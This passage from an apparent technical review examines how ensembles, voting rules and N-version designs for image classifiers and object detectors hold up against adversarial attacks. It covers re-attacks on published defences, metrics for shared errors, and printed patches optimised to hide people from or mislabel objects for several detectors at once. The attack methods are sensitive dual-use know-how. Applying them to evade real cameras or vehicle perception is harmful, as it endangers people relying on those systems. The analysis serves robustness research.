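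The designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey square, which leaves any classifier guessing, with 10% accuracy on ten classes, so the designers' attack had evidently failed. Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code, which mapped each network's output to the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results to probabilities and took another logarithm to compute the loss. Rounding errors in these steps ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then tried all nine wrong classes from five starting points each and counted a success at any step, which brought it below 5%.

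EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues, is the only one of the three with a hard vote. One of its members uses full numerical precision, while the other two store their weights in 4 and 2 bits and their activations (the values passed between layers) in 2 bits. The designers had not built an attack for the ensemble, although their code included an approximate gradient for the low-precision layers.

Tramèr and colleagues first averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. They expected to need a better loss, because a majority requires only two networks, but this attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%. It used the smaller of the two budgets in the table, and every image allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so EMPIR's accuracy at 0.1 can't be above 1.5% either. Averaging probably sufficed because none of the networks resisted attack well on its own.

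*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) describes attacks designed for an ensemble in which each member receives a differently transformed copy of the image, and concludes that the ensemble does not provide the expected robustness.

### What MORA found in diversity-trained ensembles

Yu, Gao and Xu tested their reweighing attack on ADP and on later defences that try to make members fail differently, including GAL, DVERGE and TRS. They tested soft voting, hard voting and summed logits. The attack reduced the accuracy of most of the defences to 0% or near it, with an L∞ budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. However, the DVERGE ensemble with adversarially trained members kept 38% accuracy under a majority vote.

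They give two reasons why earlier attacks had made these defences look stronger than they were. The ensembles obscure their gradients, and diversity training makes the members' gradients point in different directions, so they partly cancel when an attack simply adds them together. Diversity training is meant to make the members hard to fool together, but it also weakens the standard test, so designers can't tell from a higher score on that test alone which effect produced it.

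### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble that appeared to match or beat the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. They used a single network and attached a small classifier to each of many layers, so that these classifiers act as the ensemble's members. As input, the network takes a stack of four copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes added.

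Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an image made to fool the last layer was still classified correctly from most earlier layers. Attacks on early layers likewise left the later ones mostly unaffected. Both results show how attacks transfer between layers, much as other tests measure transfer between networks. They leave open whether one image can fool many layers at once.

To combine the layers, they designed a rule called CrossMax, which works in three steps:

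1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so that no member dominates just by using larger numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. Give each class its median score across the members, or its third-highest when the members are layers of one network, and pick the class with the highest result.

The rule is meant to stop one badly fooled member from deciding the outcome, which can happen when logits are summed. In a test with ten ordinary networks at a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in this order, 4% with neither, and 0% with the order reversed. These figures don't show whether the rule itself resists attack or makes the attacker's gradient useless.

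Under AutoAttack at 8/255, an ensemble of three such networks kept 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 points. The best adversarially trained networks on the public leaderboard scored 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100.

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that an attack designed for the multi-resolution self-ensemble defence reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Stanislav Fort could not reproduce the result and found the reason in the attack's code. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the attack ran in rounds and that each round treated the previous round's output as the original image. Every round respected the limit of 8/255, but the changes accumulated. The total was about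 31/255 after four rounds, and the default 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days.

Fort argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness when the attack stays within the limit, and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He also questions whether every attack that changes the model's classification should count as a success. In a lecture, he showed two altered images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with the model. This is weak evidence that the limit is generally too large, because he showed only two images and the audience chose from a short list of answers.

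Zhang and colleagues published a corrected version in February 2025, with results from a second team that had attacked the defence independently. They retrained the defence with the released code and averaged ten runs on 100 images. The table shows how accuracy changed as they improved the attack.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
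| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and the second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fourth row shows how Zhang and colleagues tested whether CrossMax was the source of the robustness. They made images against a copy of the defence that averages its layers instead of using CrossMax, then tried them on the real defence. If CrossMax were the source, these images should have fooled the real defence less often than images made directly against it. They fooled it considerably more often, so CrossMax had mainly been making the gradient misleading.

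Fort's figure of more than 20% doesn't contradict the corrected 13.6%, because Fort used a stronger version of the ensemble, with classifiers on all 54 layers, and gives no sample size. Both figures are well above zero, as Fort maintained, but less than half the accuracy first reported for CIFAR-100 and far below what adversarial training achieves. The corrected results support Zhang and colleagues on the main question of whether this ensemble rivals adversarially trained networks, even though their first attack was wrong.

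### How testers can catch these errors

Replacing the voter with an average worked very well against EMPIR and CrossMax, but the similar method of summing logits did not against the hardened members of Devvrit and colleagues, so a tester should try several substitutes. Relying on transferred attacks is no way around the problem. Tramèr and colleagues write that even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%. (Newer transfer attacks can do better, at least at larger budgets.)

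Too few steps are easy to detect. A tester can keep increasing them until the accuracy stops falling, which took 250 steps with ADP.

Obscured gradients can be harder to recognise, because the attack runs normally but finds few adversarial examples. Besides trying a huge budget, Zhang and colleagues used a test by Zimmermann and co-workers. It retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack on the changed network. An adequate attack should find nearly all of these examples, but the one from the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found only 60%. A test run at low numerical precision can also lose the gradient much sooner, because rounding errors are larger. Yu, Xu and colleagues put the largest error at about one part in a thousand for 16-bit numbers and one in eight million for 32-bit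 numbers.

These mistakes all make a defence look better than it is, but the accumulating perturbations made one look worse. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images to disk and test them with a separate program against the unmodified defence. Measuring each saved image's distance from the true original would have exposed their bug.

### Which defences get attacked again

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the wider record of attacks on defences. Attackers evaded ten detection methods in 2017, broke seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, and then broke all thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues chose. These numbers are not failure rates for defences in general, and Tramèr and colleagues did not sample at random. They chose only defences that had been accepted at a major conference and clearly illustrated an idea, and when they expected two to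 fail in the same way, they took only one. For ensembles, they looked for the examples that seemed strongest. They reported every defence they selected, so they did not hide failed attacks.

Other re-attacks probably have a stronger selection bias, because researchers are more likely to spend weeks on a defence that looks breakable or has attracted attention, and failed attacks are rarely published. A defence that nobody has re-attacked, such as n-ML or the voted ensembles of Devvrit and colleagues, may be strong, obscure or too demanding to test.

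Most of the ensembles that failed had members that were individually easy to attack, so their failure is weak evidence about a vote among adversarially trained networks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training remains effective against attacks designed for it, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on normal images and does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation.

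Most re-attacks report accuracy at only one perturbation budget. An accuracy of 0% at a budget of 0.01, for example, doesn't show whether redundancy forced the attacker to make a larger change than a single member would have required. Of the re-attacks described here, only He and colleagues measured that difference directly. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, so neither set of results shows how much less effective an attack would be without the parameters.

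## What N-version machine learning studies measured

Dependability researchers usually study accidental failures rather than attacks. They run several models on ordinary inputs, count how often the models fail together and calculate how much a vote would help. Many of their papers mention adversarial examples as a reason for using several models, but most of those papers don't test any attack. Good results in such a study can therefore be correct without showing much about how the vote would hold up under a joint attack.

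### Two numbers for shared errors

Machida, in the workshop paper that extended N-version programming to trained models, calculates the benefit of a second version from two numbers. The number α is the share of the better model's errors that the other model also makes on the same picture. The number β is the probability that a model that has misread one picture of an object also misreads a second picture of it. If the models have error rates f₁ and f₂, and f₁ is not the larger, both versions fail together at these rates:

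- two models, one picture: αf₁
- one model, two pictures: βf₁
- two models, two pictures: f₁ · [αβ + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)]

With error rates of 20%, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the three rates are 10%, 8% and 5.5%. Varying both the model and the picture works best here, as in most of the cases Machida plots.

These formulas count a failure only when both versions are wrong. If one version reads 20 and the other reads 70, a voter has no way to determine which is right, so a real system would have to give no output when the versions disagree to reach these rates.

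α and β are averages over inputs that occur by chance. A joint attack searches for an input that both models misread, and it can succeed whether α is 0.05 or 0.5 if such an input lies within the perturbation budget. Machida's workshop paper includes no attack and no trained models.

### Coverage and certainty

Later in 2019, Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* measured shared errors on real classifiers. Coverage is the share of test images that at least one model gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. One trio combined a small convolutional network with a random forest and a support vector machine, two older methods that are not neural networks. Another combined three neural networks with different architectures.

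| Trio and task | Best single model | Majority right | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three algorithms, digits | 98.91% | 98.07% | 99.34% | 95.61% |
| Three neural networks, digits | 99.11% | 99.10% | 99.71% | 97.66% |
| Three algorithms, Belgian traffic signs | 94.84% | 90.87% | 96.59% | 80.91% |
| Three neural networks, Belgian traffic signs | 94.84% | 94.09% | 97.46% | 87.26% |

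Machida reports the vote accuracy of 98.07%, and the other three vote accuracies can be calculated from the error overlaps in the same paper. In all four rows, the best single model is at least as accurate as the vote. Under the independence formula, the vote in the first row would be 99.85% accurate, with about one-thirteenth of its actual errors.

In the first row, the vote did worse than the convolutional network alone. Of the 10,000 digits, the vote corrected the 20 that only the network misread, but it failed on the 104 that only the network read correctly. Machida derives from this comparison that a vote of three beats its best member only if the images that only this member gets wrong outnumber those that only it gets right.

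The 99.71% coverage is therefore what a perfect selector could achieve with the three answers. A majority voter can fall short of this because it discards a correct answer whenever only one member gives it.

Machida also ran one network on four versions of each picture (the original, a shifted copy, a rotated copy and a noisy one). On digits, this raised coverage from 98.91% to 99.57%. On the 45 stop signs in the traffic-sign test, the extra pictures added no new correct answers, so coverage stayed at 93.33%. They did add disagreement, and the network read all four versions correctly for only 13 signs.

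Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *NV-DNN*, applied N-version programming to deep networks in the same year, with two related measures. As Nagao and Machida describe them, the mutual error rate measures the errors that all the models share, and the distinguished error rate measures those that only one model makes. Machida's three digit-recognition networks show why a designer needs more than these two measures. At least one network misread 234 images: exactly one was wrong on 144, two on 61, and all three on 29. A majority voter fails on the 61 as well as the 29, so errors shared by all three networks account for less than a third of its failures.

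### A bound on any voter, for a fixed set of images

An object detector can find some objects in a picture and miss others, so counting whole pictures as right or wrong is too crude. Nagao and Machida count objects instead. Suppose a picture contains a person, a bike and a dog, and both detectors find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then 2/3 and certainty 1/3. Under the older definitions, both measures would be zero because neither detector got the whole picture right.

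They show that, whatever voting rule the designer picks,

certainty ≤ reliability of the system ≤ coverage

A voter can't recover an object that every detector got wrong, and there is no reason to discard one that every detector got right. The voting rule matters only for objects that some detectors got right and others got wrong, so a designer can compare sets of detectors before choosing how to merge their boxes.

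Nagao and Machida tested seven detectors on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, in all 21 possible pairs and 35 possible trios. Some of their results are:

| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Three detectors from the YOLO family | 86.9% | 73.3% |
| YOLOv8n on five camera views | 90.3% | 68.7% |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD | 94.7% | 64.1% |

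Detectors with different architectures covered more of each other's errors than closely related ones did, and agreed less often. Nagao and Machida recommend extending a pair with the detector that has low certainty with both members. For FCOS and SSD, that rule selects RT-DETR, which raised coverage to 94.7%, compared with 94.1% for YOLOv11n. The gain is small, and all the images come from one simulated town.

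The study has no attacker, and its bound does not apply when there is one. Coverage is a fraction of a fixed set of images, each counted once, but an attacker need not draw from that set at random. All three of Machida's digit networks misread the same 29 test images, so an attacker who could pick the image would defeat any voter every time by showing one of those 29 unaltered.

Under the usual rules, the attacker alters a randomly chosen image. Security then depends on how many images have no alteration within the budget that makes all the members fail, and coverage on unaltered images gives no lower limit for that number. In Perdomo and Singer's ImageNet experiment, coverage and certainty were both 100% before the attack. Coverage was still 99% on images made against a single network, but only 36% on jointly optimised ones.

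Once an attack has produced its images, they are a fixed set, so the bound holds for them too. No voter could have been right on more than 36 of Perdomo and Singer's jointly attacked photographs. A designer could therefore use Nagao and Machida's measures to assess a system under attack by computing them on jointly attacked images, though a better attack might lower the coverage further.

### The traffic-sign reader under attack

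Gao and colleagues attacked their system, the sign reader with AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, using ten-step PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step as large as the whole budget. They used half of the German benchmark's 12,630 test images to set the voters' weights and the other half for testing.

| | No attack | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
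| AlexNet | 94.28% | 92.95% | 46.90% | 41.62% |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 96.50% | 56.77% | 51.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 98.16% | 97.32% | 55.47% | 51.12% |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 97.66% | 61.74% | 61.69% |
| Weighted hard vote | 98.16% | 97.82% | 60.74% | 60.86% |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 98.15% | 62.20% | 62.17% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the voted system is markedly more robust than a single model, but the single model they compare it with is AlexNet, the weakest of the three. Under PGD at 0.03, the majority vote beats AlexNet by 15 points and VGG16, the best member under that attack, by 5 points. FGSM barely affects the vote or any of its members, so it was too weak to test the vote.

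They do not state which network's gradients they used to make the attacked images. This matters because images made using one network's gradients would be a transferred attack on the other two.

In the weighted hard vote, each network's vote counts in proportion to how safe its errors were on the first half of the images. In an initial test, the weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNet-B0. With these weights, the result is always EfficientNet-B0's answer, because that network has more than half of the total weight. On unaltered images in the later test, the weighted vote and EfficientNet-B0 indeed have the same accuracy and the same numbers of dangerous and minor misreadings.

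The weighted vote should still match EfficientNet-B0 under attack, but at a budget of 0.03 it scores 60.74% and EfficientNet-B0 alone scores 55.47%. At 0.05 the gap is almost 10 points. Unless Gao and colleagues changed the weights for the attack, they must have tested the vote and EfficientNet-B0 on different attacked images. The vote's accuracy also rises very slightly when the budget grows from 0.03 to 0.05, which would be strange if the attack had used EfficientNet-B0's gradients. The voted system probably faced a transferred attack.

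If so, the 5-point lead over the best member comes from comparing results on different images. On the images used to test the vote, EfficientNet-B0 alone would have scored 60.74% and the majority 61.74%, a gain of one point. At 0.05 the gain is 0.8 points. On ArTS, a second set of traffic signs, the majority vote scored 90.98% under PGD at 0.03, slightly less than the 92.14% that Gao and colleagues report for EfficientNet-B0.

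The weighted soft vote, which Gao and colleagues recommend, has a clearer benefit in reducing dangerous misreadings. They grade misreadings by danger, and the worst grade includes reading 20 as 70. Under PGD at 0.03, on about 6,300 images, the majority vote made 338 misreadings of the worst grade and the weighted soft vote made 48. The two methods had nearly the same overall accuracy.

However, the recommended rule loses much of the redundancy against an attacker who knows the weights, because the attacker only has to make one network highly confident in the wrong answer. With the weights above, suppose that AlexNet and VGG16 are both certain of "20", and that EfficientNet-B0 gives "70" a probability of q and "20" the rest. The total for "70" is 0.573q and the total for "20" is 1 − 0.573q, so the system outputs "70" when q exceeds 87.3%.

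The majority version has its own weakness. In the test without an attacker, Gao and colleagues had the system use AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed. Under that rule, an attacker who makes AlexNet read 70 needs only one of the other two networks to stop reading 20, as long as those two give different answers. The attacker no longer has to make two networks choose the same wrong class, which should be the main difficulty in attacking a majority vote with many classes.

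### Restarting members that an attacker has taken over

Some attackers break into a member instead of altering its input. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues propose restarting the members in turn, whether or not anything seems wrong with them, which they call proactive rejuvenation. Each restart reloads a member from a safe place in memory, possibly with a different model, so that an attacker who has corrupted one member loses control of it before corrupting a second.

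Their fault model assumes that a member can fail for any reason, including flipped memory bits, vulnerabilities in the machine-learning software and adversarial inputs, but that the voter and the restart mechanism never fail. Each member is healthy, compromised but still answering, or not working. With three members running, the voter needs two matching answers. With two running, both answers must match, or the voter skips the decision.

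To estimate reliability, Wen and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and LeNet on the German traffic signs. They simulated a compromised member by writing a random value into one weight in its first layer, which cut average accuracy from 93.7% to 76.0%. They then modeled members moving between the three states at random times. In this model, a healthy member became compromised after 1,523 seconds on average, and the system restarted a member every 300 seconds.

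| System | Reliability without proactive restarts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two members | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three members | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two members score higher than three because a skipped decision does not count as an error. The values for three members are also somewhat suspect. The model gives a reliability of 92.7% when all three members are compromised but only 81.6% when two are compromised and one is healthy, and it is hard to see why repairing a member should make the system worse.

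Wen and colleagues then tested a three-member system, made up of three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector, in a simulated car in CARLA. They shortened the timescale so that a member became compromised after 8 seconds on average, and drove eight routes five times each. The car had no collisions in 40 runs with a restart every 3 seconds, compared with collisions in 33 of 40 runs without restarts. On one route they also tried longer intervals, and the car collided in one of five runs at 5 seconds, two at 7 and three at 9.

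This is good evidence that restarts help against corrupted members. All the cars compared had three members and a voter, so the comparison does not measure what voting adds.

The study also does not model a single image that fools several healthy members at once. Its fault model includes adversarial inputs, but its experiments corrupt weights, one member at a time. The calculation accounts for shared errors only through a fixed average of 0.37, which Wen and colleagues measured on ordinary test images. Restarting a member with the same network would not help against such an image, because the image does not damage the network's weights. Loading a different network might help, but an attacker who knows all the candidates can include them in the joint attack.

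Restarts do, however, make an attack harder for an intruder. An intruder who needs two corrupted members must corrupt the second before the system restores the first. How hard that is depends on the 1,523 seconds. Wen and colleagues took that figure from earlier work on failures in autonomous vehicles and describe it as naturally hard to estimate.

### The case for redundancy and the evidence it needs

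Engineers in other fields have long relied on diversity. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes it as a protection against uncertainty and cites aircraft controls and nuclear plant protection systems as examples. The argument applies well to neural networks because nobody can list in advance the inputs on which a network will fail. Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020), in *New Wine in an Old Bottle*, note that adding another version of a learned component requires more computation but no more programming, and use mathematical models to argue for running hundreds of diverse copies.

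Large numbers of copies help much less against a joint attack. In the flat geometry described earlier, the limit of 1.66d for a cosine of 0.365 holds even for hundreds of copies.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, go further and treat AI modules like computers in a network, some of which may lie. Byzantine fault tolerance is a family of methods for reaching agreement in such a network. To tolerate f faulty modules, the system needs 3f + 1 modules, and at least 2f + 1 must back an answer. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 modules, so they have at least one honest module in common, and an honest module does not back two different answers. With one tolerated fault, four sign readers would run side by side and three would have to agree.

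In the best-known protocol of this kind, one module proposes an answer, and the modules commit to it only after confirming with each other that they all received the same proposal. This stops a corrupted module from reporting 20 to one module and 70 to another. An adversarial image can still succeed when every module accurately reports what it computes, because the protocol makes uncorrupted modules settle on the same answer whether or not it is right.

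The fourth network raises the agreement threshold from two to three. In the flat geometry with the same cosine, an attacker facing four networks and a consensus protocol must therefore move the input about 9% further (1.32d instead of 1.21d).

deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments, and they acknowledge the central difficulty. If a single fault can flip more than f modules at once, the guarantee is void, and they therefore want modules with different designs, training data and even hardware. One of their own examples shows another limit. Four of five modules in a car take an object for a plastic bag, the fifth takes it for a person, and the car drives on. They assume that the fifth module is mistaken. The voter would do exactly the same if it were right, as happened with the 104 digits that Machida's convolutional network read correctly and the other two classifiers did not.

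Different designs do not guarantee different failures, so designers have to measure how much the failures overlap. Machida advises them to count shared errors on test data before they adopt a three-way vote. The data also has to come from conditions like those in which the system will work. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart that combined cameras with a laser scanner (LiDAR). The scanner, part of a safety monitor meant to catch obstacles in the cameras' blind spot, sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance in a laboratory test. The team's simulator had not shown this problem.

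In the same laboratory, the cart's YOLO detector often mistook a panel with a printed car for a bed. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers establish how far they can trust a simulator before relying on it. The recommendation applies to Wen and colleagues' collision results and Nagao and Machida's coverage figures, which both come from the CARLA simulator.

### The missing attack

Among these studies, only Gao and colleagues altered inputs to fool a voted system. They report the attack's budget and number of steps, but not what the attacker knew about each network. They do not look for the smallest perturbation that defeats the vote, so their results cannot show how much redundancy increases the perturbation an attacker needs. None of the studies involves queries. The designers of n-ML, by contrast, did run a white-box attack on the whole ensemble.

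The missing test is PGD on the summed losses of the three sign networks, which would take only 300 gradients per image for 100 steps towards one wrong class. Running it at several budgets, against the vote and against each network alone, would show how much larger a perturbation the attacker needs to defeat the vote than to defeat a single network. Until then, the 61.74% is best read as the sign reader's accuracy under one attack of uncertain origin. A joint attack at the same budget could well reduce it much further.

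## Patches and objects that fool several detectors or sensors

Most of the attacks so far change an image file, usually by altering every pixel slightly. An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the file and has to put something in front of the camera instead, such as a printed patch or a specially shaped object. It has to work from many distances and angles. The target is usually an object detector, which outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The attacker can therefore hide a real object or create a false one, as well as change a label.

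### How merging rules divide the attacker's work

Before a voter can count detectors' votes, it must match the boxes that refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida describe a procedure by Casado-García and colleagues that pools the boxes from all detectors and groups those with the same class label and enough overlap. It then applies one of three rules to select which groups to keep. The affirmative rule keeps every group, the consensus rule keeps a group if at least half of the detectors contributed to it, and the unanimous rule keeps it only if all of them did.

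The table shows how many of three detectors an attacker must fool, assuming that all three are right without the attack.

| Rule | To hide a real object | To create a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative (1 of 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Consensus (2 of 3) | 2 | 2 |
| Unanimous (3 of 3) | 1 | 3 |

If a voting rule requires k of N detectors to report an object, an attacker must fool N − k + 1 detectors to hide a real object and k to create a fake one. These two numbers add up to N + 1, so raising k makes objects harder to create but easier to hide. When k is greater than 1, the fooled detectors must also agree on the fake object's class and position.

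Papers define "consensus" differently, which matters when there are only two detectors. Under Nagao and Machida's definition, detection by half the detectors is enough, so consensus works like the affirmative rule and an attacker must fool both detectors to hide an object. *Evaluating object detector ensembles for improving the robustness of artifact detection* (2022) requires a majority, so both detectors must agree and an attacker can hide an object by fooling either one.

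Designers usually choose the rule for its accuracy on ordinary images. *Cost Effective MLaaS Federation* (2022) prefers the affirmative rule because the stricter ones may remove real objects, and *Enhancing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving by Optimizing Anchor Generation* (2021) uses it for driving. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) describes a common baseline that amounts to the same rule, pooling all boxes and removing duplicates. By contrast, *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) discards detections made by only one of three detectors, because most are false.

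A car that uses the affirmative rule is hard to blind, but one fooled detector can make it brake for nothing. Unanimity has a cost even without an attacker. With three different detectors on Nagao and Machida's simulated driving images, mean average precision was 58.4% under the affirmative rule, 56.0% under consensus and 48.1% under unanimity. (Mean average precision, or mAP, is a score that falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones.)

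### Optimising one patch against several detectors

To hide a person from three detectors, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + penalties

Each L measures how confidently one detector still reports the person, and the weights w add up to 1. The penalties discourage colours that the printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, optimise a patch for a T-shirt in this way:

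1. Paste the current patch onto people in training photographs, with random folds, rotation, blur and lighting.
2. Run all the detectors on the photographs and calculate the total loss.
3. Change the patch's pixels to lower the loss.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat.

The random changes in the first step stop the patch from depending on one exact view, which no camera would reproduce.

Tan and colleagues raise the weights of detectors that still find the person and add a term that keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers the weights of detectors with large losses so that they don't dominate. Tan and colleagues' method suits an attack on the affirmative rule, because such an attack succeeds only if every detector misses the person.

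Adjusting the weights made little difference in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where using fixed weights instead raised the detectors' mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Tan and colleagues found adjustment more useful for detectors that work very differently. They tried five fixed weightings for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Training never converged with one weighting, and the other four produced patches that worked mainly on one of the two detectors.

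### What a joint patch costs on each detector

In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) made patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a picture of a dog, to hide people from nine detectors. They optimised a separate patch for each detector and one against all nine. The table gives the mAP that remained, with each detector's result on unaltered photographs set to 100%. The third column shows results for the single-detector patch that worked best on average.

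| Detector | Patch made for it alone | Patch made for YOLOv4-tiny | Joint patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 11.62% | 22.80% | 15.46% |
| YOLOv3 | 28.53% | 34.69% | 30.86% |
| YOLOv4 | 14.47% | 68.89% | 44.45% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.81% | 51.26% | 49.31% |
| Deformable DETR | 22.04% | 52.51% | 40.93% |
| Average of all nine | 21.09% | 38.35% | 32.35% |

The joint patch was weaker than the dedicated patch on every detector, but stronger on average than any single-detector patch. It left the nine detectors at 32% on average, compared with 38.35% to 55.28% when one single-detector patch was used on all nine, and 21% when the attacker could switch to the dedicated patch for each detector. The gap between the joint and dedicated patches was under 4 points for YOLOv2 and 30 points for YOLOv4.

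Making the patch look harmless may weaken it more than targeting additional detectors does. Lin and colleagues also tested an older patch by Thys and colleagues, a conspicuous pattern made against YOLOv2 alone. It left the nine detectors at an average of 19.86% and beat the joint patch on each one. However, results for the same patch vary greatly between studies. Lin and colleagues found that the older patch left YOLOv4 at 12.89%, while Tan and colleagues reported 65.46%, although both used the same collection of photographs. The two teams may have pasted the patch at different sizes or used differently trained detectors, so only comparisons within one study are reliable.

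Tan and colleagues' own comparison shows how the cost depends on which detectors the attacker combines. These are their average precision scores for detecting people in digital photographs:

| Patch optimised against | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No patch) | 80.68% | 87.00% | 91.04% |
| YOLOv2 | 15.02% | 59.73% | 61.06% |
| YOLOv3 | 65.99% | 32.89% | 85.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 75.56% | 80.28% | 50.97% |
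| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 13.19% | 29.20% | 60.91% |
| All three | 27.90% | 45.35% | 46.23% |

The patch made against both YOLO detectors did slightly better on each of them than the patch made for that detector alone. The patch made for YOLOv2 alone was therefore evidently not the best possible against it. Adding Faster R-CNN as a target made the patch much less effective on YOLOv2, where the remaining score doubled.

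The merging rule determines whether the attacker has to fool all three detectors. Under consensus, the attacker can ignore Faster R-CNN and use the patch for the two YOLO detectors. Under the affirmative rule, all three must miss the person, and the best patch still leaves Faster R-CNN at 46%.

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study is about driving, but they tested their attack on two general photo collections. They optimised a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and also tested it on SSD, which they had not used in the optimisation. On the larger collection, mAP with this patch was 23.6% for YOLOv5, 29.3% for Faster R-CNN and 32.1% for SSD, compared with 47% to 59% with a plain grey patch. Including SSD in the optimisation lowered the average mAP across the three detectors only from 28.3% to 27.7%, which they considered too little to justify the extra computation.

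### Printed patches in front of a camera

Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors, and placed patches on trucks in the CARLA driving simulator. They call the success rates high but show only example pictures, so these tests don't establish how often the patch works on a road.

Tan and colleagues measured success with printed T-shirts by filming people from 2 to 4 metres away and extracting 160 images per patch. The patch made for the two YOLO detectors hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of images, from YOLOv3 in 34% and from Faster R-CNN in 21%. For the patch made for all three detectors, the rates were 44%, 21% and 17%. This second patch had worked better than the first against Faster R-CNN in digital tests but worked worse in print, although the printed results differed by only seven images.

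Distance limited the attack even more. None of the T-shirts hid anyone from YOLOv2 at 8 to 10 metres. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs about 7 metres to brake, so it would normally detect the wearer before the patch began to work. The attack is a greater threat to a security camera in a corridor. A larger patch might work from farther away.

### Did two detectors fail on the same frame?

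Tan and colleagues report each detector separately, so their results do not show how often a consensus voter would have failed. Given the separate rates for the patch made against all three detectors, two detectors could have failed together in anywhere from 0 to 60 of the 160 images. Mean average precision is even less informative because it does not show which objects a detector missed.

When the detectors' separate failure rates are high enough, they do guarantee some joint failures. Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, designed a patch for a car's bonnet that makes traffic cameras report a bus. A voter makes this kind of attack difficult, because a majority of the detectors must report the same wrong class. The table gives the percentage of cars that each detector labelled as a bus in digitally altered video.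 The last column gives the range that these rates allow for the percentage of cars labelled as a bus by at least two detectors, assuming Shapira and colleagues scored all three on the same cars.

| Patch optimised against | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.5% | 42.5% | 40.3% | 37–83% |
| YOLOv4 | 23.1% | 88.0% | 19.7% | 15–43% |
| YOLOv5s | 9.7% | 10.4% | 94.6% | 7–20% |
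| All three | 77.8% | 87.6% | 86.3% | 76–100% |

A patch made against YOLOv5s alone and transferred to the other detectors would produce a bus detection under the consensus rule for at most a fifth of the cars. The joint attack would do so for at least three quarters, even though it is less effective on each detector than the patch made for that detector. The patch made against YOLOv3 transfers far better than the one made against YOLOv5s, so the success of a transferred attack also depends on which detector the attacker knows.

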